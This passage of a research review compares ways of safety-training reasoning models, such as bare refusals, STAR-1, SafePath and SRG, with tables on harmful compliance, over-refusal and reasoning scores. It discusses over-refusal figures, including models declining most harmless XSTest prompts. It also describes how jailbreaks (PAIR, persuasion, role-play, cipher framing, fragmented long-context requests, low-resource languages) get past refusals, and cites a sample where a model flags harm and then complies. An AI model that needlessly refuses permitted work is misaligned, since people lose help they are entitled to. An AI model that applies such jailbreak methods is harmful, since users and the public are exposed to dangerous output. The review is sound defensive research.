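The main results for a small and a larger model are below. The figures for harmful responses are averages over HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, and those for reasoning are averages over three mathematics benchmarks and GPQA.

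| Training | Qwen3-0.6B: harmful responses | Over-refusal | Reasoning | R1-distilled 8B: harmful responses | Over-refusal | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.6% | 5.2% | 44.9 | 52.0% | 0.4% | 67.7 |
| DirectRefusal | 30.7% | 83.6% | 40.6 | 21.9% | 50.0% | 62.9 |
| SafeChain | 60.4% | 0.0% | 39.9 | 44.4% | 1.6% | 64.1 |
| SafePath | 60.2% | 4.4% | 44.3 | 49.7% | 0.4% | 66.4 |
| STAR-1 | 48.4% | 22.4% | 41.7 | 14.1% | 12.0% | 64.5 |
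| ThinkSafe | 37.4% | 6.4% | 44.0 | 24.9% | 1.6% | 67.6 |

DirectRefusal gave fewer harmful responses than ThinkSafe on both models, but it made Qwen3-0.6B decline 83.6% of harmless XSTest prompts. A model that declines this much has learned little about which requests are harmful. ThinkSafe substantially reduced harmful responses with almost no increase in needless refusals, and it kept the reasoning score within a point of the original.

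STAR-1 did better than ThinkSafe on the R1-distilled 8B model, with a safety average of 13.6% against 19.1%, though it reduced the model's reasoning performance more. ThinkSafe did better on Qwen3-8B, with an average of 4.5% against 15.4%. A model that writes its own training data has to know enough about safety to write good refusals, and the researchers warn that models without earlier safety training may not. The R1-distilled 8B model may have known less about safety than Qwen3-8B, which would leave more for an outside teacher to add.

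In *ThinkSafe*'s rerun, SafePath barely changed either model, whereas Jeung and colleagues found that harmfulness fell sharply. On StrongREJECT, the R1-distilled 8B model still gave harmful responses to 51.4% of prompts, down from 54.0%. The two papers score StrongREJECT differently, but that can't explain such a large difference in SafePath's effect. More likely, the model in the rerun never learned to write the primer. *ThinkSafe* trained with low-rank adapters, which probably change the model more slowly than full fine-tuning does. If it also kept SafePath's original schedule of 20 steps, the model would have changed very little. Merely inserting the primer had a large effect in Jeung and colleagues' tests, so a model that wrote it reliably should have improved. Counting how often the primer appeared in the rerun's outputs would show whether the model had learned to write it.

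The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of trace length either. The datasets range from SafeChain's 40,000 examples to the 40 harmful prompts that SafePath uses for the 8B model. SafeChain and ThinkSafe include many harmless prompts, while DirectRefusal has none. ThinkSafe may also benefit from its filter, because Llama Guard 3 both selected its training data and scored the harmful responses.

### Recognising harm or refusing more

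Ten DirectRefusal examples were enough to make s1.1-7B refuse most harmful requests. Ten examples from STAR-1 worked better in Xie and colleagues' tests, raising the share of safe responses to 98.2%. Ten examples can't teach a model what counts as harmful across three test sets, so it must have learned most of that earlier. Xie and colleagues conclude that safety training mainly activates knowledge the model already has.

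But the ten STAR-1 examples also made the model decline 69.8% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, all of which it had answered before. They may have activated a habit of refusing anything that looks suspicious, which takes much less knowledge than telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The model declined 56.2% of the harmless prompts with ten harmful examples from R1-Act, compared with 18.8% with the full dataset, which includes harmless examples.

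The same doubt applies to the primer. It doesn't tell the model to refuse, but a model that starts by thinking about safety is more likely to find a reason to. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* reports that inserting the primer into four newer models reduced harmful compliance but increased needless refusals in all of them. A cue therefore seems to work best when the model can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones but fails to act on the difference. If the model can't tell them apart, the cue makes it more cautious about both.

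A longer trace could help in those cases by giving the model room to work out the difference, but these experiments don't test that directly. The nearest test is in *ThinkSafe*, which removed the traces from the refusals and kept them in the harmless examples. The safety average of the R1-distilled 8B model rose from 19.1% to 33.7%, and its reasoning score fell from 67.6 to 64.1, so the self-written traces helped that model. Replacing them with the eight-token primer, on the same prompts and with the same training, would show how much of that benefit a cue can provide.

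## Which targets protect against jailbreaks not seen in training?

Zhang and colleagues trained their models on harmful requests in 20 disguises, so even the models that learned bare refusals had been trained on disguised requests before they were tested with PAP and PAIR. A stricter test is to train models only on plain harmful questions and then attack them with disguised ones. In this test, models trained on targets with reasoning did far better than models trained on bare refusals, although reasoning before the answer explained only part of the difference.

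Developers can't avoid the problem by training on every disguise. OpenAI's *Trading Inference Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes the standard way to make a model robust, adversarial training, as solving

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{t\in T} L\bigl(f(t(x)),\,y\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the correct response, $f$ is the model, $L$ is the loss, and $T$ is a set of disguises that leave the correct response unchanged. The developer trains the model against whichever disguise in $T$ works best. But nobody knows in advance every disguise an attacker might invent. The developer can use a written policy to decide whether a request in a known disguise deserves a refusal, but not to find new disguises. The model therefore has to learn something from its training examples that carries over to disguises outside $T$.

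### Why bare refusals might teach surface cues

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* that training on bare refusals doesn't determine which rule a model learns for refusing. Suppose every harmful training prompt is a short, blunt question that names a crime. The model could learn to refuse requests that would help someone do harm, or it could learn to refuse short, blunt questions that name crimes. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, so they have the same loss, and the second is easier to learn. The difference appears only on requests unlike the training prompts, such as a request for a phishing email written as a scene in a play, which the first rule would refuse and the second would not.

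Training on a reasoning trace narrows the set of rules the model could learn. To predict a sentence such as "the recipients could lose money", the model has to represent the email's purpose, which the surface rule ignores.

To make the argument more precise, Wang, Qin and colleagues borrow an inequality from the theory of domain adaptation, which deals with models that train on one kind of data and face another:

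$$\epsilon_{\text{test}}(M) \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{train}}(M) + d_M(p_{\text{train}}, p_{\text{test}}) + \lambda.$$

The error $\epsilon$ is the attack success rate of the model $M$, either on prompts like those in training, with distribution $p_{\text{train}}$, or on the new attacks, with distribution $p_{\text{test}}$. The term $d_M$ measures the distance between the two distributions in the model's internal representations. The last term, $\lambda$, is the error that remains even for the best single rule the model could apply to both kinds of prompt.

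The inequality sets an upper limit on error. If all three terms on the right are small, the model must resist the new attacks, but if $d_M$ is large, it may or may not resist them. The original theorem is about binary classifiers, which only loosely resemble a model that writes answers. It also doesn't cover reasoning, so it can't show that a trace would reduce $d_M$.

One of the 8-billion-parameter models trained on bare refusals complied with 3.5% of plain harmful questions and 92% of persuasive ones. If we take 3.5% as the training error, $d_M$ and $\lambda$ must together account for at least 88.5 points. A better target might help if most of that were $d_M$, but no target would help much if most of it were $\lambda$, because persuasion would then be beyond what the model could handle.

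The evidence on $d_M$ comes only from plots. Wang, Qin and colleagues recorded the models' internal activity on different prompts and plotted it along the two directions in which it varied most. After training on bare refusals, plain harmful questions formed a group separate from harmless requests, but disguised harmful questions were mixed in with the harmless requests. After training on reasoning, nearly all the disguised questions were separate from the harmless requests and closer to the plain harmful questions. This is what we would expect if the surface-cue argument is right. But nobody calculated $d_M$ itself, and two groups that overlap in a two-dimensional plot may be easy to separate along one of the thousands of directions it leaves out.

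### What sampling many answers can show

The evidence on $\lambda$ comes from a best-of-N test. Wang, Qin and colleagues sampled up to 128 responses to each prompt and counted the attack as a failure if Llama Guard 3 judged at least one of them safe. For the 8B model trained on bare refusals, taking 64 samples lowered attack success from 45.5% to 5% on role-play jailbreaks and from 92% to 32% on persuasion. They conclude that the model has enough latent safety knowledge, but that training on bare refusals does not reliably bring it out.

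The test is very generous. If each response to a prompt has a chance $s$ of being safe, the attack succeeds in this test only when all $N$ responses are unsafe, which has probability

$$(1-s)^N.$$

A model that refuses 5% of the time and otherwise complies would have an attack success rate of under 4% with 64 samples. The low rates therefore show only that the model's likely responses include a refusal, and they don't measure what a user would get from a single response. An attacker can also sample repeatedly, and needs only one harmful answer. Against a model that refuses 95% of the time, 64 tries would have about a 96% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

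A developer could turn best-of-N into a real defence by having a guard model choose which response to show, but then the guard model, rather than the trained model, would be recognising the harm.

It's also unclear how far the safe responses show that the model knows to refuse. Garbled and off-topic replies count as safe, and random sampling produces more of them than always choosing the most probable token. Reading a sample of the safe responses would show how many were deliberate refusals. For 16 of the 50 persuasive prompts, the 8B model gave no safe response in 64 attempts, so if it knows to refuse those prompts, it almost never does.

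### The same harmful questions with two targets

In the main experiment, Wang, Qin and colleagues used Meta's Llama-3.1 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which had no earlier training in following instructions or refusing. They trained the models on 5,000 plain harmful questions and 30,000 ordinary requests, with GPT-4o as the teacher. One version of each model learned to answer the harmful questions with a bare refusal. The other learned Safety Reasoning with Guidelines (SRG), in which a reasoning trace precedes the refusal.

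To produce the traces, the researchers gave GPT-4o each question with a set of guidelines in front. GPT-4o had to work in steps, consider several approaches, stop regularly to reflect, and give each step a safety score between 0 and 1, then review the scores and revise its answer accordingly. The guidelines covered how to think rather than which requests to refuse. The researchers used a Llama model to check that each trace followed the guidelines and Llama Guard 3 to check that each answer was a refusal. They removed the guidelines before training.

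The models had not seen any of the tested jailbreaks in training. Jailbreak Chat is a set of popular role-play prompts, Self Cipher makes the conversation look like an exchange in cipher, and Past Tense turns the request into a question about history. Persuasion is the same kind of attack as PAP. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | 8B, bare refusal | 8B, SRG | 70B, bare refusal | 70B, SRG |
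|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 3.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Jailbreak Chat | 45.5% | 4% | 70% | 4% |
| Self Cipher | 58% | 0% | 94.5% | 0% |
| Past Tense | 50% | 17% | 40% | 19% |
| Persuasion | 92% | 44% | 72% | 38% |
| PAIR | 96% | 68% | 94% | 58% |

Training on either target nearly eliminated compliance with plain harmful questions, so a developer who tested only those would see no reason to prefer one. The models differed sharply when the questions were disguised. On Jailbreak Chat, a single response from the 8B SRG model was about as safe as the best of 64 from the model trained on bare refusals.

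SRG did worst against PAIR, partly because the attack was much stronger here than in the experiments on trace length, where PAIR had three attempts. Wang, Qin and colleagues ran 20 lines of attack with three rounds each, and counted the model as having failed if any of those 60 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, rates of 96% and 68% would correspond to about 5% and 2% per attempt. These figures are rough because real questions differ in difficulty, but they suggest that SRG more than halved the chance that any one attempt would work, though an attacker who made all 60 attempts would still succeed most of the time.

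Wang, Qin and colleagues also trained the models on a smaller set of 800 harmful questions and 2,500 ordinary requests. For the 8B model trained on bare refusals, moving from the small set to the large one raised the attack success rate for Jailbreak Chat (from 31.5% to 45.5%), Self Cipher (50% to 58%) and persuasion (84% to 92%), and lowered it only for Past Tense. With SRG, the larger set lowered the success rate of every attack, including persuasion (72% to 44%). This is better evidence for the surface-cue argument than the pictures are, because extra examples of the same kind reinforce a surface rule as readily as a good one, so there is no reason to expect them to help against disguises.

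The 70B model trained on bare refusals was also easier to fool with Jailbreak Chat and Self Cipher than the 8B model. A more capable model may be better at playing a role or following an unusual format. But size isn't the only difference between the two, because the researchers trained the larger model with low-rank adapters and the smaller one by full fine-tuning.

SRG had similar effects on three other base models. With the large dataset, attack success on Jailbreak Chat fell from 66.5% to 19% for Gemma-2-9B, from 49.5% to 11% for Mistral-7B and from 54% to 4.5% for Qwen2-7B. SRG did worse than bare refusals only for Gemma with the small dataset, where the model complied with 39% of plain questions after SRG and 30.5% after bare refusals.

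The comparison keeps the harmful questions and the teacher the same, but probably not the harmless examples. After training on the small dataset, the 8B model solved 66.9% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K with SRG and 8.3% with bare refusals. Refusals could hardly cause such a difference, so the SRG versions of the ordinary requests presumably contained reasoning too. In that case the experiment compares a model that reasons about every request with one that never reasons. With the large dataset, the gap on GSM8K shrank to about five points for the 8B model. Both models also averaged two to three points higher with SRG than with bare refusals over five tests of programming, mathematics and tool use.

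*Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) also reports that training on safety reasoning makes models less vulnerable to unfamiliar and adaptive attacks. In another experiment, however, training on bare refusals protected against jailbreaks better than training on reasoning based on written rules.

### Which part of the reasoning helped

Wang, Qin and colleagues then removed parts of the guidelines and retrained an 8B model on the small dataset.

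| Target | Plain questions | Jailbreak Chat | Self Cipher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 7.5% | 31.5% | 50% |
| Reasoning in steps | 2% | 30% | 2.5% |
| Reasoning, with reflection and safety scores | 1% | 11% | 2% |
| Full SRG, with the answer based on the scores | 0.5% | 4.5% | 0.5% |

Training on step-by-step reasoning almost defeated Self Cipher but barely helped against Jailbreak Chat, where 60 of the 200 attacks succeeded, compared with 63 after training on bare refusals. The two attacks probably work in different ways. A Self Cipher prompt presents the conversation as if it were in code and shows the model harmful questions with answers. A model that responds at once may just continue the pattern, while writing a reasoning trace breaks the pattern by making the model consider the request. A Jailbreak Chat prompt tells the model to answer as a character with no rules, and the model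 can still follow that instruction after recognising that the request is harmful.

For example, in one sample output, the model trained on reasoning alone is asked for help planning violence. It writes in its trace that the request is concerning and involves illegal activity, but then prepares two responses, as the prompt instructed, and gives the harmful one. Yong and Bach found the same failure in most cases of self-jailbreaking.

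Adding reflection and scores cut attack success on Jailbreak Chat from 30% to 11%, the largest drop in percentage points. But the model could still ignore its scores. In one case, it gave its draft a safety score of 0.0, the lowest possible, and then presented the draft as its answer. The last guideline made the trace end with a check of the lowest score and a decision based on it, which cut attack success to 4.5%. The full SRG model also drafted harmful content for the same prompt, but it scored the draft 0.3, decided to refuse directly, and did.

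So the most useful reasoning was the part that connected the assessment to the answer. This fits the results for unedited traces, which often contain a sound assessment but no firm rejection. It also fits the finding that long and short reasoning worked about equally well, since one or two sentences are enough to turn an assessment into a decision.

The experiment doesn't fully explain why the last step works. Each added guideline changes the trace's content but also makes it longer. The closing check is also nearly the same in every example, including a statement that the model should refuse "without hesitation", so it might work mainly as a rehearsed sentence, like the fixed one that ends an R1-Act trace. Testing a version with the firm decision but no scores would help show whether it does. The training method is also uncertain. Wang, Qin and colleagues say that they used low-rank adapters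 for this experiment, but the figures for bare refusals and full SRG are identical to those in their main comparison, where they describe full fine-tuning of the 8B model. If only the two intermediate versions used adapters, that could explain some of the differences.

SRG can also produce harmful reasoning that its attack success rates don't measure. In their guidelines, the researchers told GPT-4o to analyse freely because users would not see its thoughts, and they scored only the final answers. A trace that drafts a harmful plan and then rejects it therefore counts as safe. That may be acceptable for a company that hides its traces, but not for open models, whose users can read them.

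### Better instructions and weaker teachers

When Wang, Qin and colleagues read the successful PAIR attacks, they found that most relied on invented characters or situations. At test time, they added a one-sentence reminder before each prompt, telling the model to attend to safety even in virtual situations. Attack success against the SRG models fell from 68% to 14% at 8B and from 58% to 4% at 70B. For the models trained on bare refusals, the reminder had no effect at 8B and lowered attack success only from 94% to 84% at 70B.

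The contrast suggests that SRG had taught the models to use a safety consideration when given one, whereas bare refusals left them no reasoning step in which to apply it. But the researchers wrote the reminder after seeing what worked, so PAIR was no longer an unseen attack for them. The 4% shows how well a developer can patch a known weakness, but it is little evidence of how well the models would resist a new attack.

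They also added considerations to the training data by using extended guidelines, a kind of checklist of ten matters for the teacher to examine, including the user's intent, the historical context and the law. With GPT-4o as the teacher, attack success on the 8B model fell from 17% to 12% for Past Tense and from 44% to 30% for persuasion. The extended guidelines also raised the teacher's limit from six steps to fifteen, so the improvement could come from more thinking rather than from the ten matters.

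The choice of teacher mattered more. With the original guidelines and traces from the R1-distilled 32B model, the trained 8B model complied with 18% of plain questions and 64% of Past Tense attacks, which is worse than after training on bare refusals from GPT-4o. The extended guidelines lowered these rates to 2% and 34%. Every training example still ended in a refusal, so filtering for safe answers again didn't make up for poor reasoning. SRG's advantage over bare refusals therefore depends on a teacher that reasons well about safety.

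### Protection without reasoning

If bare refusals fail because the model still represents disguised harmful requests like harmless ones, changing those representations directly should work too. Wang, Qin and colleagues compared SRG with two methods that do this without traces. Representation rerouting (RR) disrupts the internal activity that would lead to harmful text. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the model's internal activity during training to provoke harmful answers, and teaches it to behave safely anyway. All three started from the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

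| Measure | Chat model | SRG | RR | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak Chat | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Past Tense | 21% | 6% | 2% | 2% |
| Persuasion | 32% | 26% | 4% | 2% |
| Over-refusal (XSTest) | 5% | 8% | 1% | 20% |

LAT and RR both beat SRG on Past Tense, and they beat it by a wide margin on persuasion, where SRG improved on the original chat model by only three prompts out of 50. LAT made the model more robust but also led it to decline a fifth of the harmless prompts. RR appears not to have this problem, but its training data included XSTest, so its over-refusal rate isn't a fair measure.

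RR's lead may also depend on details of its training. For the table, Wang, Qin and colleagues used the model that RR's developers released. When they trained their own version with the developers' code, it complied with 13% of Past Tense attacks and 12% of persuasive ones. Applying RR to the SRG model cut these rates to 3% and 8%, lower than with either method alone in that comparison.

Training on bare refusals generalises badly, but these results weaken the case for written reasoning, because a model can learn to resist unfamiliar jailbreaks without it. Combining SRG with the retrained RR improved results, which suggests that the two methods don't protect against exactly the same attacks. The released RR and LAT models still did better than the combination on both Past Tense and persuasion.

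### Encoded requests and other languages

A trace should have a clearer advantage when the model must decode a request before judging it. OpenAI reports that deliberative alignment generalises strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios, and illustrates the method with a request written in a simple letter-substitution code. In its trace, o1 decodes the message into a request for help avoiding detection by the police, identifies the code as a probable attempt to get around the rules, and refuses. After decoding, the model has the familiar task of judging a plain question. In terms of the bound, the trace turns a prompt from $p_{\text{test}}$ into one from $p_{\text{train}}$.

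This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI's announcement gives one example and no success rates for encoded or foreign-language prompts. SRG's success against Self Cipher doesn't test it either, because that attack's prompts aren't actually encoded. OpenAI's training also had a second stage, which used reinforcement learning, in which a reward model with access to the safety policies scored the responses. Any generalisation could come from that stage as well as from the reasoned examples.

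*On Deliberative Alignment*, a commentary on the method, adds that the jailbreaks in OpenAI's tests were essentially designed against models that don't reason in this way. A reasoning trace gives the model a chance to recognize a disguised request, but attackers have since found ways to exploit the reasoning itself. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) cites several such attacks, including one aimed at o1 and o3.

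Languages pose a similar problem to codes. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) tested three chat models on 572 harmful prompts in each of 14 languages. Two of them did by far the worst in Yoruba, where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 82.9% of the prompts and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 74.9%. Adding refusals in more languages to the training data does not always help. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three small models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, and the models became less safe.

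Reasoned targets might do better if the model decodes a foreign-language prompt and reasons in English, but many reasoning models reason in the language of the prompt. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, a small project that extended STAR-1 to other languages, found that translating the traces as well as the prompts helped more than translating the prompts alone. It suggests, without claiming proof, that English traces teach safety in a form the model won't use when it reasons in another language.

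### Harmful aims that the model has to infer

All these attacks disguise a request that is still in the prompt. Fu and colleagues tested a harder case, in which no part of the prompt states the harmful aim. They split each of 100 harmful requests into incomplete pieces, placed the pieces in a text of up to 64,000 tokens, and ended with a neutral question. The model has to put the pieces together to find the harmful request. As a control, they also placed each request in the text whole.

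The first test covered 15 models that were current around the beginning of 2026. When the request appeared in full, an average of 95% to 100% of responses were safe, depending on the length of the text. When the models had to infer the request, the average was 55% with no surrounding text and 42% with 64,000 tokens of it. GPT-5.2 gave safe responses to more than 70% of the inferred requests in the longest texts, while Gemini 3 Flash did so for fewer than 15%.

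The open reasoning model gpt-oss-20b could evidently work out what the pieces meant, but it often failed to judge whether the result was harmful. Fu and colleagues built harmless puzzles in the same way, and the model solved between 95% and 100% of them at every length. With harmful aims of the most complex kind, it gave a safe response only 40% of the time in the longest texts.

Fu and colleagues tested whether safety training for reasoning models carries over to this case. They compared the R1-distilled 7B model with and without training on two of the targets described earlier. STAR-1 trains the model to write long reasoning that cites policy, and SafePath trains it only on the eight-token primer. The table shows the share of safe responses for the three kinds of inference, in order of complexity.

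| Model | Stated | Two pieces | Chain of three | Missing link | Average, inferred | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 7B | 72% | 29% | 26.3% | 47.5% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| with SafePath | 100% | 78% | 84% | 85% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| with STAR-1 | 100% | 56% | 52% | 57% | 55% | 36.4% |

Both targets gave perfect results on stated requests. They also made responses to inferred requests safer, but 18% of SafePath's and 45% of STAR-1's were still unsafe. Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not necessarily teach it to examine its own conclusions.

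SafePath's lead is surprising because its training contains no safety analysis. One explanation is that the primer leaves the rest of the reasoning trace unconstrained. The model starts with safety in mind, works out the request's aim in its own way, and can return to the primer when that aim becomes clear. STAR-1's traces come from prompts whose harm is visible from the start, so they show how to judge a request stated at the outset, but not one that emerges halfway through.

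Another possible explanation is that SafePath made the model suspicious of everything. On XSTest, the model with the primer refused 41.2% of harmless prompts, up from 1.6%. STAR-1 led to over-refusal at nearly the same rate but helped much less on inferred harm, so general caution can't easily explain the whole gap between them. But an odd collection of fragments may look more suspicious than an XSTest question. Running the two trained models on the harmless puzzles would show how often they refuse those.

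The scoring also makes a weak model look safer than it is. Fu and colleagues counted a response as unsafe only if it got the maximum score of 5 for fulfilling the harmful aim, so a confused or partial answer counted as safe. The untrained 7B model was safest on the requests with a missing link, which require the most inference, probably because it failed to work out many of them. The 15 larger models were on average least safe on those requests.

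Longer thinking does seem to help when a model has to infer the harm. Fu and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b, a setting that controls how much the model thinks. In the longest texts, the share of safe responses rose from 12% at low effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. With no surrounding text, it rose from 72% to 91% and then only to 92%. Traces from gpt-oss-20b suggest that more thinking mostly helps the model notice the harm, and helps less in making it act on what it notices. The share of responses that put the pieces together without recognising the harm fell from 72.7% at low effort to 13% at high effort, while the share that gave a warning and complied anyway fell from 20.3% to 10%.

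The model trained on reasoning alone in the SRG experiment had the same weakness when it called a request harmful and then complied. The results on reasoning effort also limit the finding that short traces protect about as well as long ones, because that finding comes from tests where a model could recognize the harm in a sentence or two. However, the reasoning-effort results come from changing how long a trained model thinks, which is different from changing the length of its training targets. Nobody has yet trained matched models on short and long safety reasoning and compared them on requests whose harm they have to infer.

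## Does citing a policy in the trace add anything?

There is little evidence that models learn more from traces that quote safety rules than from equally careful traces that don't. The traces in STAR-1 and OpenAI's deliberative alignment both cite a written policy, and both projects produced safer models, but both also made other changes that could explain the improvement. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a controlled test. It found that training on reasoning over detailed rules protected models no better than training on reasoning guided by one simple rule and some examples, and less well than training on bare refusals.

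### Four uses of a written policy

A developer can show the policy to the teacher model, so that its refusals follow the rules. The traces can quote the policy, so that the student learns the wording as well as the decisions. The developer can also put the policy in the prompt whenever someone uses the finished model, so the model doesn't have to memorize it. In reinforcement learning, a reward model can score how well responses comply with the policy. Most methods combine several of these, so a good result for the combination doesn't show which of them helped.

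It is especially easy to confuse showing the policy to the teacher with quoting it in the trace. A teacher that has read a rule against obtaining personal data might respond to the request for a phishing email by writing "the recipients could lose control of their accounts, so I should refuse". The rule has shaped this trace without appearing in it. A teacher can also quote a rule word for word in the trace and then misapply it.

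### How deliberative alignment teaches the policy

OpenAI begins with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. Each prompt is labelled by category of risk, and OpenAI puts the rules for that category in the system prompt. The model writes a trace that refers to the rules, followed by an answer. A reward model that is also given the rules scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones. It then deletes the rules from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples.

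Write $s_c$ for the rules in category $c$, $p_0$ for the original model and $p_\theta$ for the model in training. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(r,a)\sim p_0(\cdot\mid s_c,\,x)}\bigl[\log p_\theta(r,a\mid x)\bigr],$$

where the average covers only the traces $r$ and answers $a$ that pass the filter. The rules influence the examples, but the model in training sees only the request $x$. This technique is known as context distillation.

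The model learns from the quotations only because the rules are deleted from the prompt. If the rules stayed there, it could predict a quoted passage by copying it, and training would do little to make it memorise the passage. Without them, it has to recall the passage from its weights and work out from the request which category applies.

But the deletion would change the model's behaviour even if the traces quoted nothing, because the rules would still determine which requests are refused in the examples and why. The quotations add only the wording. OpenAI thinks the wording matters. It contrasts its method with Constitutional AI, Anthropic's earlier technique, which uses written principles only to produce training labels, so the trained model never learns the principles themselves.

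In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the same reward model scores the responses. In the full paper on the method, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024) summarise their ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) as showing that fine-tuning on the traces gives the model a strong starting point, and that reinforcement learning then refines its safety reasoning. This finding is about the two stages of training, and it doesn't show whether the same traces would have been as good a start without the references to policy.

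At least one developer has used the same method without the policy citations. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a model with the safety policy in its system prompt wrote several candidate traces and answers for each request. A judge model discarded those that helped with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. A separate model then rewrote the remaining traces to read as general deliberation over safety principles instead of a recitation of the policy. The developers removed the policy from the prompt, as OpenAI had done. This was a design decision rather than a finding, but it shows that a developer can have the teacher follow a policy without training the student to recite it.

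### STAR-1

Wang and colleagues built an open version of the fine-tuning stage. They gathered 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates and near-duplicates, which left 40,961. DeepSeek-R1 then answered each one, citing the policies for the request's categories. The eight policies draw on the usage policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, and each has an objective and a list of rules and responses.

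GPT-4o then scored every example out of ten for safety, for whether it applied only relevant rules, and for the accuracy of its reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three. The researchers cut these to 1,000 by removing examples one at a time from the most over-represented sources and categories.

They compared the result with SafeChain, whose traces don't cite a policy, and with 1,000 of their own examples that had scored lower. The table gives two R1-distilled models' average scores on four safety tests (the share of safe responses) and five reasoning tests.

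| Training data | 1.5B: safety | 1.5B: reasoning | 7B: safety | 7B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.8% | 44.2 | 45.4% | 60.4 |
| SafeChain, 1,000 examples | 66.1% | 41.3 | 67.1% | 60.6 |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 71.3% | 40.0 | 70.6% | 59.7 |
| STAR-1, lower scores | 76.0% | 41.6 | 83.9% | 57.7 |
| STAR-1, full marks | 90.3% | 43.0 | 93.3% | 57.4 |

With the same number of examples, STAR-1 produced an average safety score 25 points higher than SafeChain. Wang and colleagues credit policy-based reasoning, since even their lower-scoring examples beat SafeChain by 13 points. The other 12 points came from choosing better examples. Because both STAR-1 sets cite the policy, citation can explain at most about half of the lead, unless the higher-scoring examples also cited the rules more accurately. They may have, since relevance to the policy was one of the three scores.

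Differences other than citation could also explain the remaining 13 points. More than half of SafeChain's prompts are harmless, so a random 1,000 examples would include only about 450 harmful ones, while all of STAR-1's are harmful. STAR-1's teacher was also stronger and had instructions about when to refuse, while SafeChain's had none. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, such instructions lowered attack success under PAIR by 37 points, even though there was no policy to quote.

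Some of the lead probably comes from the models being more cautious. After training on STAR-1, two of the models failed to help with an average of 31% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o turn the harmful requests into similar harmless ones and added as many as 915 of these, with helpful answers, to the training data. The failure rate on XSTest fell to 22%, and the safety score fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

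They also deleted the traces from STAR-1 altogether, which lowered the safety of three reasoning models by between 5 and 36 points. But that removes the reasoning along with the citations.

### Detailed rules against a simple rule with examples

Jin and colleagues suspected that detailed rules make a model rigid. In their example, a model that follows the rule "refuse all cyberattack generation" would decline to help an instructor who hosts a simple website for students to attack. They compare the problem to law, where precedents show how a statute applies to particular circumstances, and propose giving models example cases as well as a rule.

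They tested this on two models with 8 billion parameters, the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the reasoning model Deepthought-8B. The training requests were harmful questions from BeaverTails in twelve categories. Each model learned to answer 500 of them in one of three ways:

- **Bare refusal.** The target is one fixed sentence, "I am sorry, but I cannot comply with the request."
- **Detailed rules.** The model wrote its own traces while it could see the rules for the relevant category, with instructions to cite the passages that applied.
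- **Simple rule with cases.** The model again wrote its own traces, but it saw only a minimal rule, to reflect well on social norms and the law, and some example cases for the category.

For a question about an untraceable poison, the trace with detailed rules quotes the ban on facilitating violent crime, then goes through the rules about assuming good intentions and being helpful and sets each aside. In the trace from the simple rule, the reasoning is that the information could be used to hurt people and may be illegal to provide, with no mention of a policy or case.

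The researchers attacked the trained models with the 313 requests in StrongREJECT. The table shows attack success rates.

| Target | Llama: plain | Llama: PAIR | Llama: PAP | Deepthought: plain | Deepthought: PAIR | Deepthought: PAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0.6% | 44.4% | 19.4% | 6.2% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Bare refusal | 0.0% | 37.1% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Detailed rules | 1.8% | 38.0% | 15.0% | 2.9% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
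| Simple rule with cases | 0.3% | 30.5% | 12.2% | 0.3% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

Detailed rules never did better than the simple rule with cases. On Deepthought-8B under PAIR, the difference is only about four requests, which could easily be chance. On Llama under PAIR and Deepthought under PAP, the gaps are seven to nine points, about twice their standard errors. These results are moderate evidence against detailed rules.

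The simple rule with cases also caused fewer needless refusals than either of the other targets. It raised over-refusal on XSTest from 12.0% to 14.8% for Llama and from 11.2% to 13.4% for Deepthought, while bare refusals raised it markedly.

The detailed rules did worse than the simple rule even though their training examples were cleaner. GPT-4o graded the traces and answers written with the detailed rules, and the researchers kept only the requests for which both got the best score, which left 603 of 5,509 for Llama. They apparently didn't filter the traces written with the simple rule, and some of those were flawed or complied with the request.

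However, some of the unfiltered traces contained no reasoning. In one sample, the "analysis" is only a stock refusal. The simple-rule target was therefore partly a bare refusal, which may have helped it, since bare refusals worked well here.

The data for Llama was also limited. After filtering, the researchers took at most 50 requests from each category, which left no more than 257 different requests, and repeated some to reach 500. Only one concerned weapons of mass destruction, and four concerned self-harm.

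Even a perfect version of this experiment wouldn't isolate the effect of citing a policy, because the two targets differ in what the model saw when it wrote the traces as well as in what the traces quote. The examples may have helped, or the detailed rules may have led to worse reasoning whether or not the traces cited them.

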